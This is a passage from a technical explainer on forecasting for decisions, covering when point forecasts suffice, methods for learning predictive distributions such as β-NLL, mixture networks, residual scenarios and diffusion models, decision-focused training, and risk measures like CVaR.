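$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)\mid x]\ \le\ \min_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}[c(a_{\text{plug}}(\hat y),Y)\mid x]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[c(a_{\text{plug}}(m(x)),Y)\mid x].$$

The cost of the optimal action can't be higher than the cost of acting on the best single number, because acting on a number still means taking one of the available actions. The cost of acting on the best number, in turn, can't be higher than the cost of acting on the mean, because the mean is one of the numbers to choose from. The difference between the first cost and the third is the value of the stochastic solution. Decision-focused learning with a single number can recover the part between the second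 cost and the third, but training can't recover the rest. For the shop's Saturday the three costs are 60, 60 and 80, so one number is enough.

One number is always enough when every available action is the plug-in action for some forecast, because some forecast then leads to whichever action is optimal. The lunch stall meets this condition because the owner makes as many lunches as are forecast. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if one of a commuter's routes is always the slowest, no forecast leads to it, but the commuter never needs to take it.

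A single number fails when the optimal action is not the best response to any single outcome. Schutte and colleagues prove that one number falls short whenever the optimal action is dominated, meaning that some other action is better for every possible outcome. Taken literally, that can never happen, because an action that is better for every outcome is also better on average. Their two examples meet a weaker condition, in which some other action is better for each outcome but that action varies with the outcome. The optimal action does tolerably well for every outcome.

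### An investor who should split the money

In the first example, an investor divides some capital every year between a bank that pays 5% and a share whose return is equally likely to be anything from −100% to +170%. Gains and losses compound. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves three-quarters of the money, although the average return is zero. Growth over many years therefore depends on the average logarithm of each year's growth factor. If the investor keeps a fraction $x$ in the bank and the share returns $r$, the goal is to maximise

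$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+0.05\,x+r\,(1-x))\big].$$

Someone who knew the return in advance would put everything in the share if $r$ was above 5% and everything in the bank if it was below. A single forecast leads to the same two choices:

| Kept in the bank | Forecasts that lead to it | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any return above 5%, including the mean of 35% | −0.7% |
| 46.5% | None | 13.2% |
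| Everything | Any return below 5% | 5.0% |

A forecast of exactly 5% makes all splits look equally good, so it doesn't single out 46.5% either. Acting on the mean is the worst choice in the table, and an investor who keeps doing it will eventually lose almost everything. The best single forecast is any number below 5%, which at least puts the money in the bank. Holding a mixture only makes sense for an investor who is unsure what the share will do, so a forecast treated as certain gives no reason to hold one.

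Two scenarios are enough to lead the investor to the right action, even though they describe the true distribution poorly. If the forecaster reports that the share will return either −50% or +130%, each with probability one half, the investor's best split keeps about 46.5% in the bank.

Schutte and colleagues prove a general version for continuous actions. Suppose that if the outcome were known, the best action would always put each component at one end of its allowed range, but the action with the lowest expected cost lies inside that range. Then no single forecast leads to the optimal action.

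### Parts that can go back to the shop

The second example is a covering problem, in which a planner buys sets of items to meet an uncertain requirement. Here, a technician is preparing for a job that is equally likely to need both of two spare parts or neither. Each part costs 4 on its own, and a kit containing both costs 7. The shop refunds 3 for an unused single part but nothing for a kit. Fetching a missing part during the job costs 7.

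| Bought in advance | Cost if the job needs neither | Cost if the job needs both | Expected cost | Forecast that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14 | 7 | Neither part |
| One part | 1 | 11 | 6 | That part only |
| The kit | 7 | 7 | 7 | Both parts |
| Two separate parts | 2 | 8 | 5 | None |

The best plan is to buy the parts separately, but a technician who is sure of needing both will buy the cheaper kit, and one who is sure of needing neither will buy nothing. Separate parts cost 1 more than the kit, which is worth paying only because the technician might want to return them, and a technician who treats a forecast as certain sees no value in refunds. The mean forecast is that the job needs half of each part. The technician can only buy whole parts, so this forecast leads to the kit.

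The three costs in the ordering are therefore 5, 6 and 7. The best single forecast is that the job will need exactly one part, although it never does. This forecast leads to a half-measure that costs less on average than preparing for either of the outcomes that can occur.

### Forecasting the outcome that fits the plan

Both problems leave room for adjustment or compromise that one forecast can't express. Surprisingly, Homem-de-Mello, Valencia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Forecasting Outside the Box* that one scenario is enough for a large class of two-stage problems, in which the planner commits to a plan, sees the outcome, and then pays for corrections. The theorem applies when the cost of correcting is linear and neither the price nor the effect of a correction depends on the outcome. Newsvendor problems belong to this class, as do many models in energy, logistics and capacity planning.

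The right scenario is the outcome that the optimal plan would meet exactly, with nothing left to correct. For the lunch stall on a windy day, that is a demand of 138.4. If the forecast is $\hat y$, the cost of making $a$ lunches falls by 9 for each extra lunch until $a$ reaches $\hat y$, then rises by 1 for each extra lunch. The slope of the expected cost at any $a$ is a weighted average of −9 and +1, and it is zero at the optimal order. Setting $\hat y$ to the optimal order makes the single-scenario cost lowest there too, because its slope changes from −9 to +1 at that point. The general proof uses the same argument in many dimensions, with no assumption about the shape of the noise.

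The forecaster must already know the optimal plan to construct the scenario, so the theorem doesn't save any work on a single decision. It is useful when there are many decisions in different situations $x$, because a predictor can learn from past data which scenario to report for each $x$, by training on the cost of the resulting plans. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues found that this performed very well on three problems, one of them with real data. Their theorem also lends some support to electricity system operators who plan with one demand forecast plus a margin chosen by experience, since the right margin gives the same plan as the full distribution.

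The scenario may be impossible, and it ignores how the uncertain quantities vary together, so it is useless as a forecast. Also, when several plans tie for best under the scenario, the theorem guarantees only that one of them is optimal for the full distribution.

Schutte and colleagues add that the proof assumes the forecaster may choose every constant on the right-hand side of the second-stage constraints, as though all of them were uncertain. In the technician's problem, one of those constants is fixed, because it belongs to the rule that nobody can return more parts than they bought. When part of the right-hand side is fixed, a suitable scenario may not exist.

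*Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025) gives another case, which can be described as a call centre. Three calls will come in, and they are equally likely to be all in French or all in German. A bilingual agent costs 6. A French-speaking agent and a German-speaking agent cost 9 together, and each costs less than a bilingual agent. A lost call costs 30 or 32, depending on the language. Three bilingual agents can answer every call for 18. But if the manager plans for a fixed number of French calls and a fixed number of German calls, specialists are always cheaper, so no such forecast leads to hiring bilingual agents. The best single forecast is three calls in each language, which leads to six specialists at a cost of 27. Acting on the mean of 1.5 calls in each language, with part-time agents allowed, costs 60 on average, including lost calls.

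If the calls in French always came in the morning and those in German in the afternoon, separate morning and afternoon forecasts would solve the problem, but one constant forecast for the whole day still would not. Er and Liu derive conditions on the costs and on who can serve whom that determine whether a suitable forecast exists for every distribution of demand. When it exists, it can be much easier to learn than the joint distribution of demand across all customers and hours. For patient arrivals at a hospital, their corrected forecast led to lower costs than the mean and two versions of scenario averaging. When demand changed over time, a scenario-averaging method needed about 20 times as much training data to match the corrected forecast.

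*Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) argues for single numbers on similar grounds. It proves that they are sufficient for a large class of convex one-stage problems, as long as the predictor learns from the decisions, and notes that a predictor needs far fewer parameters to output a number than a distribution. The class cannot include every convex one-stage problem, because the investor's problem is one and a single number is not sufficient for it.

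Liu observes that a point forecast will generally not be enough when the decision has more components than the uncertain quantity, so comparing the two counts gives a rough warning sign. Suppose a café uses a temperature forecast to decide how much soup, ice cream and salad to prepare. If it treats each forecast as certain, its plans for all temperatures from cold to hot form a single curve through the possible combinations of the three. On a day that could turn out either cold or hot, the best plan may be a combination off that curve, which no single temperature would produce.

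### Three experiments

Schutte and colleagues tested how much this matters on three tasks in which a single number should fall short.

- **Portfolio.** The investor's problem with ten securities, drawn at random from a set of real market data, and a bank paying 8%. They repeated the test with five random draws.
- **Covering.** A larger version of the technician's problem with computer-generated data, repeated seven times.
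- **Route.** A driver plans a tour past a set of customers without knowing which of them will need a visit. Missing a customer who needs one costs a penalty. The driver can also book a direct trip to a customer and cancel it for free. With full knowledge, nobody would book a direct trip, because adding the customer to the tour is cheaper. This task also used computer-generated data, and they repeated it ten times.

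Schutte and colleagues compared neural networks of the same size. One learned the mean from squared error, and the decision-maker acted on that mean. In a second version, they added 16 of the network's past errors to the mean and chose the action with the lowest average cost over the 16 resulting scenarios. The remaining networks were trained on the cost of decisions. Their outputs were a single number, two scenarios, eight scenarios, or a point in the space of actions. In the last case, the decision-maker takes the permitted action nearest to that point, so the network in effect predicts the action itself.

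The figures are average hindsight regret on test data, from the May 2025 first version of the paper. Schutte and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026.

| What the decision-maker acts on | Portfolio (%) | Covering | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 2.4 | 551.1 | 127.9 |
| Mean plus 16 past errors | 2.3 | 300.5 | 26.9 |
| Decision-focused number | 3.0 | 309.6 | 55.2 |
| Two learned scenarios | 2.1 | 216.8 | 34.0 |
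| Eight learned scenarios | 1.9 | not run | 12.6 |
| Learned action | 1.7 | 251.1 | 17.0 |

On the route task, a decision-focused number had less than half the regret of the mean. The mean plus 16 past errors had half the regret of the decision-focused number, even though its training ignored the decision. Having several scenarios therefore helped more than having one well-chosen number. Eight scenarios trained on the quality of the resulting decisions brought regret down further, to 12.6. Part of that gain may come from learned scenarios being able to differ between calm and noisy cases, whereas the 16 past errors, like the stall's fixed buffer, come from the same pool every time.

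Using eight learned scenarios instead of the mean would save a driver about 115 per route. Two scenarios did less well, probably because they can only give each customer a probability of 0, one half or 1 of needing a visit.

On the portfolio task, the decision-focused number was worse than the mean. Schutte and colleagues attribute this mainly to the flat cost that also affects the shop's forecast. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the investor's all-or-nothing choice the same, so the network did not learn at all. The differences on this task are small, and the spread between repetitions was as large as 0.3. Still, across the three tasks, every comparison between the last three rows and the first three was statistically significant except the one between two scenarios and the mean plus 16 errors on the route task.

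In preliminary runs, scenarios from a standard family of distributions always did worse than scenarios the network could place freely. Schutte and colleagues chose all three tasks because the theory predicts that a single number will fail on them, so the results indicate how large the loss can be but provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

### One number serves one set of costs

A number that suits one decision-maker can be a bad guide for another. Suppose a flower seller and a newspaper seller work next to the lunch stall and have the same demand on windy days, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. All three receive the stall's forecast of 138.4 and treat it as certain:

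| Seller | Cost of a missed sale | Cost of a leftover | Best order | Expected cost of the best order | Expected cost of ordering 138.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunches | 9 | 1 | 138.4 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Newspapers | 1 | 1 | 100 | 23.9 | 41.3 |
| Flowers | 1 | 3 | 79.8 | 38.1 | 121.0 |

Ordering the mean would cost the flower seller 47.9, so a forecast tuned to someone else's costs is much worse for this seller than a mean forecast. The seller also cannot correct the tuned forecast, because 138.4 could come from a mean of 100 with a lot of noise or from a mean of 130 with very little.

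The same thing happens to a single user whose costs change. The supplier of pump seals should stock ten when a missing seal costs 9 and none when it costs 1. If the factory renegotiates the penalty for late delivery, a predictor trained on the old costs will keep giving the old answer until somebody retrains it. A supplier who knows that the factory needs ten seals in three months out of ten can quickly work out the new stock. A weather service would need a separate number for each user, because some should act on a 1% chance of bad weather and others only on a much higher one.

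Biased numbers also make it difficult to judge who forecasts well. If one forecaster reports 100 for windy days and another reports 138.4, the first has an expected squared error of 900 and the second about 2,380. But the first forecast costs the lunch stall 119.7 a day and the second 52.6. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warns that comparing point forecasts by a standard measure of error can lead to badly wrong conclusions unless the measure fits the task. Forecasters need to know in advance how they will be scored or which feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

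In slides for a 2012 talk, Gneiting recommended deriving point forecasts from probabilistic ones. At the ferry terminal, one forecaster would then publish a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the three sellers would derive their own point forecasts of 138.4, 100 and 79.8.

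## How is a predictive distribution learned and turned into an action?

A forecaster who publishes a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 for windy days has to learn the 30 from records that hold one demand figure per day. The records don't contain the true standard deviation, so the forecaster can't train a model by comparing its predicted spread with the true one. The methods below train a model without it in different ways, and they can represent different shapes of noise.

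### A mean and a variance

The simplest step beyond a mean forecast is a network with two outputs, a mean $\hat\mu(x)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$. The forecaster trains it to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under the normal distribution with that mean and variance. Taking minus the logarithm of the normal density and dropping a constant gives the loss for one record:

$$\ell=\log\hat\sigma(x)+\frac12\left(\frac{y-\hat\mu(x)}{\hat\sigma(x)}\right)^2.$$

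Widening the spread raises the first term and lowers the second. For a given mean, the average loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error, so the model can learn the spread from its errors without any measurements of the spread itself. The lunch stall can then order $\hat\mu+1.28\,\hat\sigma$.

The trouble is that the network can lower this loss without improving its mean. Suppose that on days when a smaller ferry runs, the stall has 70 customers, give or take 5, but early in training the network still forecasts 100:

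| Forecast for small-ferry days | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 5 | 20.1 |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 30.4 | 3.9 |
| Mean 70, standard deviation 5 | 2.1 |

Widening the spread achieves nine-tenths of the possible improvement. It also slows further learning, because the gradient that corrects the mean is $(\hat\mu-y)/\hat\sigma^2$, which is 37 times weaker with the wider spread. If training stops there, the owner makes 139 lunches on small-ferry days and throws away about 69 of them.

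Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, produced this failure on a seemingly trivial task, fitting a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error found the curve in about 100,000 updates. One trained on the normal likelihood still fit poorly after 10 million, and changing the optimiser, the settings or the architecture did not help. This second network assigned a small variance to the parts of the curve it happened to fit early, so those parts got large corrections. It assigned a large variance to the rest and increasingly ignored them. In a dataset for predicting object motion, the ignored records were the most important ones because they captured the physical interactions.

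Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each record's loss by $\hat\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that weight as a constant when computing gradients. The correction to the mean becomes $(\hat\mu-y)/\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}$, so $\beta=0$ is the ordinary likelihood and $\beta=1$ corrects the mean exactly as squared error does. At the stall:

| Size of the correction to the mean | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ |
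|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fitted day (error 5, spread 5) | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Small-ferry day (error 30, spread 30.4) | 0.03 | 1 | 30 |

Seitzer and colleagues found that $\beta=0.5$ generally gave the best compromise between an accurate mean and a good likelihood, but they do not recommend one value for every problem. A large error may come from real noise, in which case it is sensible to give the record less weight, or from a pattern the network hasn't learned yet. The loss does not distinguish between these cases.

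*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) separates the mean and variance outputs more strictly, by preventing the variance loss from changing either the mean or the internal features that the two outputs share. The paper also proposes checking the network's mean against that of an equally powerful network that predicts only the mean. If the mean-only network is more accurate, learning the variance has made the forecast worse.

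Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, train the mean on squared error and the variance on the likelihood, and let the variance loss influence the shared features at a tenth of full strength. They were estimating properties of air pollution particles that are expensive to measure, and they note that inflated variances are a particular problem when data are scarce. Their system reached a 9.6% higher $R^2$ (the share of variation that the forecasts explain) with 45.6% fewer measurements, but it also included a new rule for choosing which samples to measure, so the gain is not all due to the training loss.

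Jiang and colleagues include epistemic uncertainty in a simple way, by training several networks from different starting points. The average of the networks' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part. If three networks forecast 95, 100 and 105 customers for a calm day, each with a standard deviation of 5, the total variance is 25 + 16.7 = 41.7. The standard deviation rises from 5 to 6.5, and the stall's buffer rises from 6.4 lunches to 8.3.

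None of this changes the normal shape of the predicted distribution. If the outcomes are not normal, even perfect likelihood training gives the normal distribution with the right mean and variance. In the pump seal example, the supplier used that distribution to choose a stock of 8.9.

### Quantiles

Quantile regression makes no assumption about shape. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, the forecaster trains a network output $q$ on the pinball loss:

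$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\tau\,\max(y-q,0)+(1-\tau)\,\max(q-y,0).$$

This is the newsvendor cost with $u=\tau$ and $v=1-\tau$, so the best $q$ is the $\tau$ quantile. A network trained at the 90% level therefore learns the lunch stall's order directly, and for this one cost, quantile regression and decision-focused learning are the same. One network with outputs at 25%, 50% and 90% can predict the orders for the flower seller, the newspaper seller and the lunch stall.

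The method gives no information about quantiles between the chosen levels. Suppose the seal supplier has correct quantiles at 10%, 50% and 90%, which are 0, 0 and 10 seals. If a missing seal costs 4, the supplier needs the 80% quantile, and linear interpolation between the two nearest levels gives 7.5 seals. Stocking 7.5 has an expected cost of 8.25, compared with 7.0 for stocking ten. Adding levels reduces this problem but can create another, because the loss doesn't prevent the estimated 80% quantile from exceeding the estimated 90% quantile. Quantiles of several outcomes, such as demand in each hour of a day, also don't show how the outcomes vary together.

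### Mixtures of bell curves

A mixture density network outputs several normal distributions and a weight for each:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\ \mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big),\qquad \sum_k\pi_k(x)=1.$$

The forecaster learns the predictive distribution by minimising $-\log p(y\mid x)$. A mixture of two components, centred on −1 and +1, describes the hikers' avalanche well, and the camp then correctly appears as the safest place.

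These networks are hard to train. If two components start out identical, they receive identical corrections and stay identical, so a network with five components may end up using only one or two. The loss also has no lower limit, because a component centred exactly on a recorded outcome gives that outcome an ever higher density as it narrows. This is a serious problem for mixed-type noise, where the same value recurs. With a component centred on zero seals and a weight of 0.7, the density at zero is 28 for a standard deviation of 0.01 and 2,800 for 0.0001. Training can keep lowering the loss this way while the forecast for overhaul months hardly improves. Setting a minimum width for the components prevents this, but a separate output for the probability of exactly zero, as in the rain forecasts, is a better solution for a lump.

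Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues also report instability on real data, but their figures are hard to interpret. On housing, protein and energy datasets with two-peaked outcomes, their mixture network had a root-mean-square error of 0.525, against 0.346 for a network trained on squared error. If the mixture's errors come from single random draws, as those on their artificial data probably do, a perfect model would have had an error of about 0.49, so instability explains only a small part of the gap. A network trained on three quantiles had an error of 0.338 and reproduced the overall distribution of outcomes about as well as the mixture. On bike-rental data with three peaks, the mixture network did best on every measure.

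### Past errors as scenarios

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a family of distributions by reusing the errors that the mean forecast has made before. Schutte and colleagues did this with 16 errors from a single pool for all situations. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Data-Driven Sample Average Approximation with Covariate Information*, analyse the method, and their 2022 revision of the paper lets the scenarios adjust to the size of the noise. They assume that outcomes follow

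$$Y=f(X)+q(X)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the mean, $q$ the spread, and $\varepsilon$ an error with mean 0 and variance 1 whose distribution is the same in every situation. The procedure is:

1. Fit a model $\hat f$ of the mean.
2. Fit a model $\hat q$ of the spread, using the squares of the first model's errors.
3. Standardise each past error by dividing it by the spread predicted for that day: $e_i=(y_i-\hat f(x_i))/\hat q(x_i)$.
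4. For the new situation $x$, build the scenarios $\hat f(x)+\hat q(x)\,e_i$, and move any impossible value, such as negative demand, to the nearest possible one.
5. Choose the action with the lowest average cost over the scenarios.

Take three past days at the lunch stall:

| Past day | Forecast | Predicted spread | Demand | Error | Standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | 5 | 94 | −6 | −1.2 |
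| Windy | 110 | 30 | 116 | +6 | +0.2 |
| Windy | 90 | 30 | 120 | +30 | +1.0 |

Tomorrow will be calm, with a forecast of 100 customers and a spread of 5. The scenarios are 94, 101 and 105. The average cost over these scenarios is 20 for making 100 lunches, 14.3 for 101 and 5 for 105, which is the lowest for any number of lunches. For a windy day with the same forecast and a spread of 30, the scenarios are 64, 106 and 130, and the best order is 130. Without the standardising step, the scenarios for both days would be 94, 106 and 130. The owner would then make 130 lunches on the calm day too and waste about 30.

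Three scenarios are too few to estimate the cost reliably. The estimate for making 105 lunches was 5, but if calm-day demand is normal with a standard deviation of 5, the average cost is 9.2. That is still close to the lowest possible average cost, 8.8.

The method has an advantage when several quantities are uncertain, such as the sales of three products. Each past day supplies one error for each product, so if the products tend to sell well on the same days, the scenarios contain that pattern. In this case $q(x)$ is a matrix that also describes how the errors vary together.

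Errors on the training data are usually too small. If a very flexible model fits its past days perfectly, every error is zero, every scenario equals the mean and the method gives the plug-in action. Kannan and colleagues therefore also propose leave-one-out errors. For each past day, the forecaster refits the model without that day and records the error of its forecast for that day. They expect this to help most when data are limited, though it requires fitting one model per record.

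A poor spread model can also produce bad scenarios. If it had put the first calm day's spread at 1 instead of 5, that day's standardised error would have been −6, and the windy day would have a scenario of −80 customers, which the fourth step changes to zero. A standardised error of +6 would add a scenario of 280 customers, and with three scenarios the stall would prepare for it.

Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2021), in *Heteroscedasticity-aware residuals-based contextual stochastic optimization*, prove that the chosen action approaches the optimal one as data accumulate, if the models of the mean and the spread approach the truth and the cost never jumps as the outcome changes. Newsvendor costs meet the second condition, but the shop's fixed loss of 200 whenever a queue forms does not. The extra cost of the chosen action shrinks as fast as the errors of the two models. With many features,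 flexible methods such as nearest neighbours can learn slowly. A simple formula may be wrong but learns faster, and in the paper's computational experiments it could be the better choice when data were limited.

It is more restrictive to assume that only the size of the noise changes. If the distribution of demand has one peak on calm days and two on windy ones, pooling the standardised errors gives both kinds of day the same blend of the two shapes.

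### Generative models

A generative model produces scenarios directly and can in principle learn any shape, including one that changes from case to case. Diffusion models, which GenCast uses for weather, are the best-known kind. To train one, the forecaster takes a recorded outcome $y_0$, mixes it with normal noise $\epsilon$, and asks a network to identify the noise:

$$y_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,x)\rVert^2.$$

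Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (almost pure noise). To produce a scenario, the forecaster starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at a time.

The loss is again squared error, but the result does not collapse to the mean, because the network averages only over outcomes that fit the partly cleaned value. In the avalanche example, where the outcome is −1 or +1, a value of 0.7 fits both gullies almost equally well when noise makes up 99% of the variance, and the average outcome given that value is 0.07. When noise makes up half of the variance, the average outcome for the same value is 0.76. When it makes up a tenth, a value near 0.95 almost certainly came from +1. Each run drifts towards one gully or the other, and about half end in each.

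The original diffusion method runs the network about 1,000 times per scenario, though later models need fewer runs. The probability that a diffusion model gives to an outcome has no simple formula, so forecasters work with a lower bound on the likelihood. The output is also continuous, so forecast rainfall will not be exactly zero on a dry day unless the forecaster adds a rule for that.

The decision-maker has to average each action's cost over many scenarios before choosing. *Diffusion DFL* (Yeh, 2025) gives a short proof that drawing a single scenario and acting as if it were certain can't beat the optimal action, and usually does worse, even when the model is perfect. If the owner of the lunch stall makes as many lunches as one random draw from the true windy-day distribution, the average cost is 169. Making the mean number costs 119.7 on average, and choosing the number with the lowest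 average cost over many draws costs about 52.6.

### Scoring a distribution

Forecasters need a measure of quality for choosing among these methods. One option is the likelihood loss used for training, averaged over new data. Another is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which can also be written with the forecast's cumulative distribution $\hat F$:

$$\text{CRPS}(\hat F,y)=\int\big(\hat F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau\big(y,\hat q_\tau\big)\,d\tau.$$

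Here $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 when $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat q_\tau$ is the forecast's $\tau$ quantile. The second form sums pinball losses, so the CRPS is the average newsvendor cost over users with every possible cost ratio, all weighted equally. In the long run, no forecast scores better than the true distribution on either measure. But the two measures can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and either ranking can differ from the one based on a particular user's costs.

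Suppose that windy-day demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and that one forecaster's distribution is too narrow and another's is too high:

| Forecast | Likelihood loss | CRPS | Lunch stall's expected cost | Newspaper seller's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: mean 100, spread 30 | 3.90 | 16.9 | 52.6 | 23.9 |
| Too narrow: mean 100, spread 15 | 4.71 | 18.3 | 66.6 | 23.9 |
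| Too high: mean 115, spread 30 | 4.03 | 19.0 | 57.9 | 26.9 |

The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, but the high forecast has the better likelihood. The stall should prefer the high forecast because it estimates the 90% quantile better, while the newspaper seller needs only the median, which the narrow forecast gets exactly right. The likelihood gives the same ranking as the stall's costs here because it heavily penalises outcomes far outside the forecast's range. For other costs it would be the wrong score to use. Only the average cost of a user's own decisions always ranks forecasts correctly for that user.

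### Training through the optimiser

If forecasts should be scored by the cost of the decisions they lead to, a forecaster can train a predictive distribution directly on that cost, as decision-focused learning does for single-number forecasts. This is difficult because the model's parameters $\theta$ affect the cost only through an optimisation. The model produces scenarios, the optimiser picks the action $a_\theta$ with the lowest average cost over them, and the real outcome $Y$ then determines what that action costs. Training requires working out how a small change in $\theta$ changes this final cost $F$.

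At the chosen action, the model's own expected cost is flat, since otherwise the optimiser would have gone further. A change in $\theta$ tilts it slightly, and the action moves until it is flat again. How far it moves is the tilt divided by the curvature. For a single action without constraints, Yeh's derivation reduces to

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=-\,\mathbb E\big[c'(a_\theta,Y)\big]\cdot\frac{\partial_\theta\,\mathbb E_\theta\big[c'(a_\theta,\hat Y)\big]}{\mathbb E_\theta\big[c''(a_\theta,\hat Y)\big]},$$

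where primes are derivatives with respect to the action, $\hat Y$ is a scenario from the model, and $\partial_\theta$ acts only on the distribution of the scenarios. The first factor is the real slope of the cost, estimated from recorded outcomes. The fraction, with its minus sign, is how fast the action moves.

With the forecast that is too narrow, the stall orders 119.2 lunches and runs out on 26% of windy days, so one more lunch would save 1.61 on average. Raising the model's mean by 1 adds one lunch to the order and saves that amount, while raising its standard deviation by 1 adds 1.28 lunches and saves 2.06. Training will therefore raise both, even though the mean was already correct. A model trained this way may reach a good order with a distribution that describes demand badly, so, like the tuned single-number forecasts, it is unsafe for someone with different costs to use.

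For a diffusion model, the tilt takes the most computation. One method holds the random noise fixed and traces how each scenario shifts through every denoising step, which requires keeping all the steps in memory. Another keeps the scenarios fixed and raises the probability of those that push the action in the right direction. This second method needs the gradient of each scenario's log probability. A diffusion model has no formula for that gradient, so *Diffusion-DFL* (Zhao, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) substitutes the gradient of the ordinary training loss.

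On the power-scheduling task described below, the first method used 60.75 GB of graphics memory and had a decision cost of 3.15. The second used 3.50 GB with 50 scenarios, for a decision cost of 3.18, and 0.83 GB with 10 scenarios, for a decision cost of 3.21. The paper's introduction gives 0.13 GB for the second method, but its memory chart assigns that figure to ordinary training. The second method was also unstable until the researchers changed how often training samples each noise level.

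*Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains generative models on the decisions they lead to, taking risk into account. Sun and Liu (2026) build the downstream objective into a diffusion model that generates scenarios for stochastic programming.

### A test on power scheduling

Zhao and colleagues compared several of these methods on a task that Donti and colleagues introduced in 2017. An operator decides each day how much electricity to generate in each of the next 24 hours. Every unit of shortage costs 50 and every unit of excess costs 0.5, with a further cost of half the squared gap between output and demand. Output can't change by more than 0.4 units from one hour to the next. The data cover more than eight years of demand on a regional American grid, and the networks see the previous day's demand, temperatures, the temperature forecast and the calendar. The figures are averages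 over ten runs:

| Model | Trained on | Prediction error | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number per hour | Squared error | 0.120 | 41.2 |
| Normal distribution | Likelihood | 0.117 | 5.6 |
| Diffusion model | Its usual loss | 0.147 | 7.9 |
| Schedule directly, no forecast | Decision cost | | 4.4 |
| Single number per hour | Decision cost | | 4.3 |
| Normal distribution | Decision cost | | 3.7 |
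| Diffusion model | Decision cost | | 3.2 |

The first version of the paper, *Diffusion-DFL* (2025), has the same figures but no row for the network that outputs a schedule directly. The normal and diffusion rows at the bottom show results for the better of two ways of computing the gradient.

The table leaves out the prediction errors of the models trained on decisions because the reported values, between 2.9 and 5.0, are inconsistent with the reported costs. If the direct network's schedules missed demand by the reported 4.7, the squared term alone would add about 11 per hour to the cost, more than the reported total of 4.4. The two figures must be on different scales. The errors of the models trained in the usual way are consistent with the costs. With normal errors of 0.12 in every hour and no limit on changes in output, scheduling the mean would cost about 58 a day, and adding the best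 fixed buffer would cut that to about 5.

Two models with almost the same prediction error, 0.120 and 0.117, differ in decision cost by a factor of seven. Because a shortage costs 100 times as much as an excess, the operator should schedule roughly the 99% quantile of demand (a little lower because of the squared term). An operator who schedules the mean is short in about half of all hours. Predicting a normal distribution lets the operator add a buffer above the mean, which accounts for most of the improvement in the table.

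The diffusion model can represent everything the normal model can and more, yet with ordinary training it did worse (7.9 against 5.6). Zhao and colleagues don't examine why, but its less accurate average forecast probably contributed. The schedule also depends on the far upper tail of demand, where records are few and which the usual diffusion loss doesn't especially emphasize. Training on decision cost corrected this and cut the diffusion model's cost by 60% and the normal model's by about a third.

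A single-number forecast trained on decision cost did much better than either distribution trained in the usual way. One number per outcome is enough here, as at the lunch stall, because an operator who treats a forecast as certain will schedule exactly that amount, provided it respects the limit on hourly changes.

For the same reason, the form of the forecast can't explain why the point forecast led to a cost of 4.3 and the diffusion model to 3.2. A perfectly trained point forecast would have done as well here as any distribution, so the gap must come from how well each network learned from a limited set of days. The test is good evidence that training a distribution through the optimiser can work better in practice, but it doesn't show that this operator needs one.

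The stock-portfolio task in the same paper is closer to the investor's problem, where a single-number forecast is not enough even in theory, and its reported gap is much larger. The diffusion model earned an average return of about 4%, compared with 0.07% for a single-number forecast, with both trained on decisions. But the paper describes these as next-day returns, and gaining 4% a day would multiply an investment more than 10,000 times in a year of trading. Until that figure is explained, the power-scheduling result is more reliable.

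## Does the answer change for a decision-maker who dislikes risk?

A commuter can take either of two roads to work. The main road takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the back road takes 32 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. A commuter who wants the lowest expected travel time needs only the two means and takes the main road. But the main road takes longer than about 55 minutes one day in twenty, while the back road takes longer than about 37 minutes equally often. Someone who would be in trouble after 55 minutes may reasonably prefer the back road, and needs more than the two means to see why.

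### Measuring a bad day

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the quantile of the cost at a chosen level $\beta$, such as 95%:

$$\text{VaR}_\beta(a)=\min\{t:\ P(c(a,Y)\le t\mid x)\ge\beta\}.$$

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst $1-\beta$ share of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it equals

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(a)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(a,Y)-t,\,0)\mid x\big]\Big\}.$$

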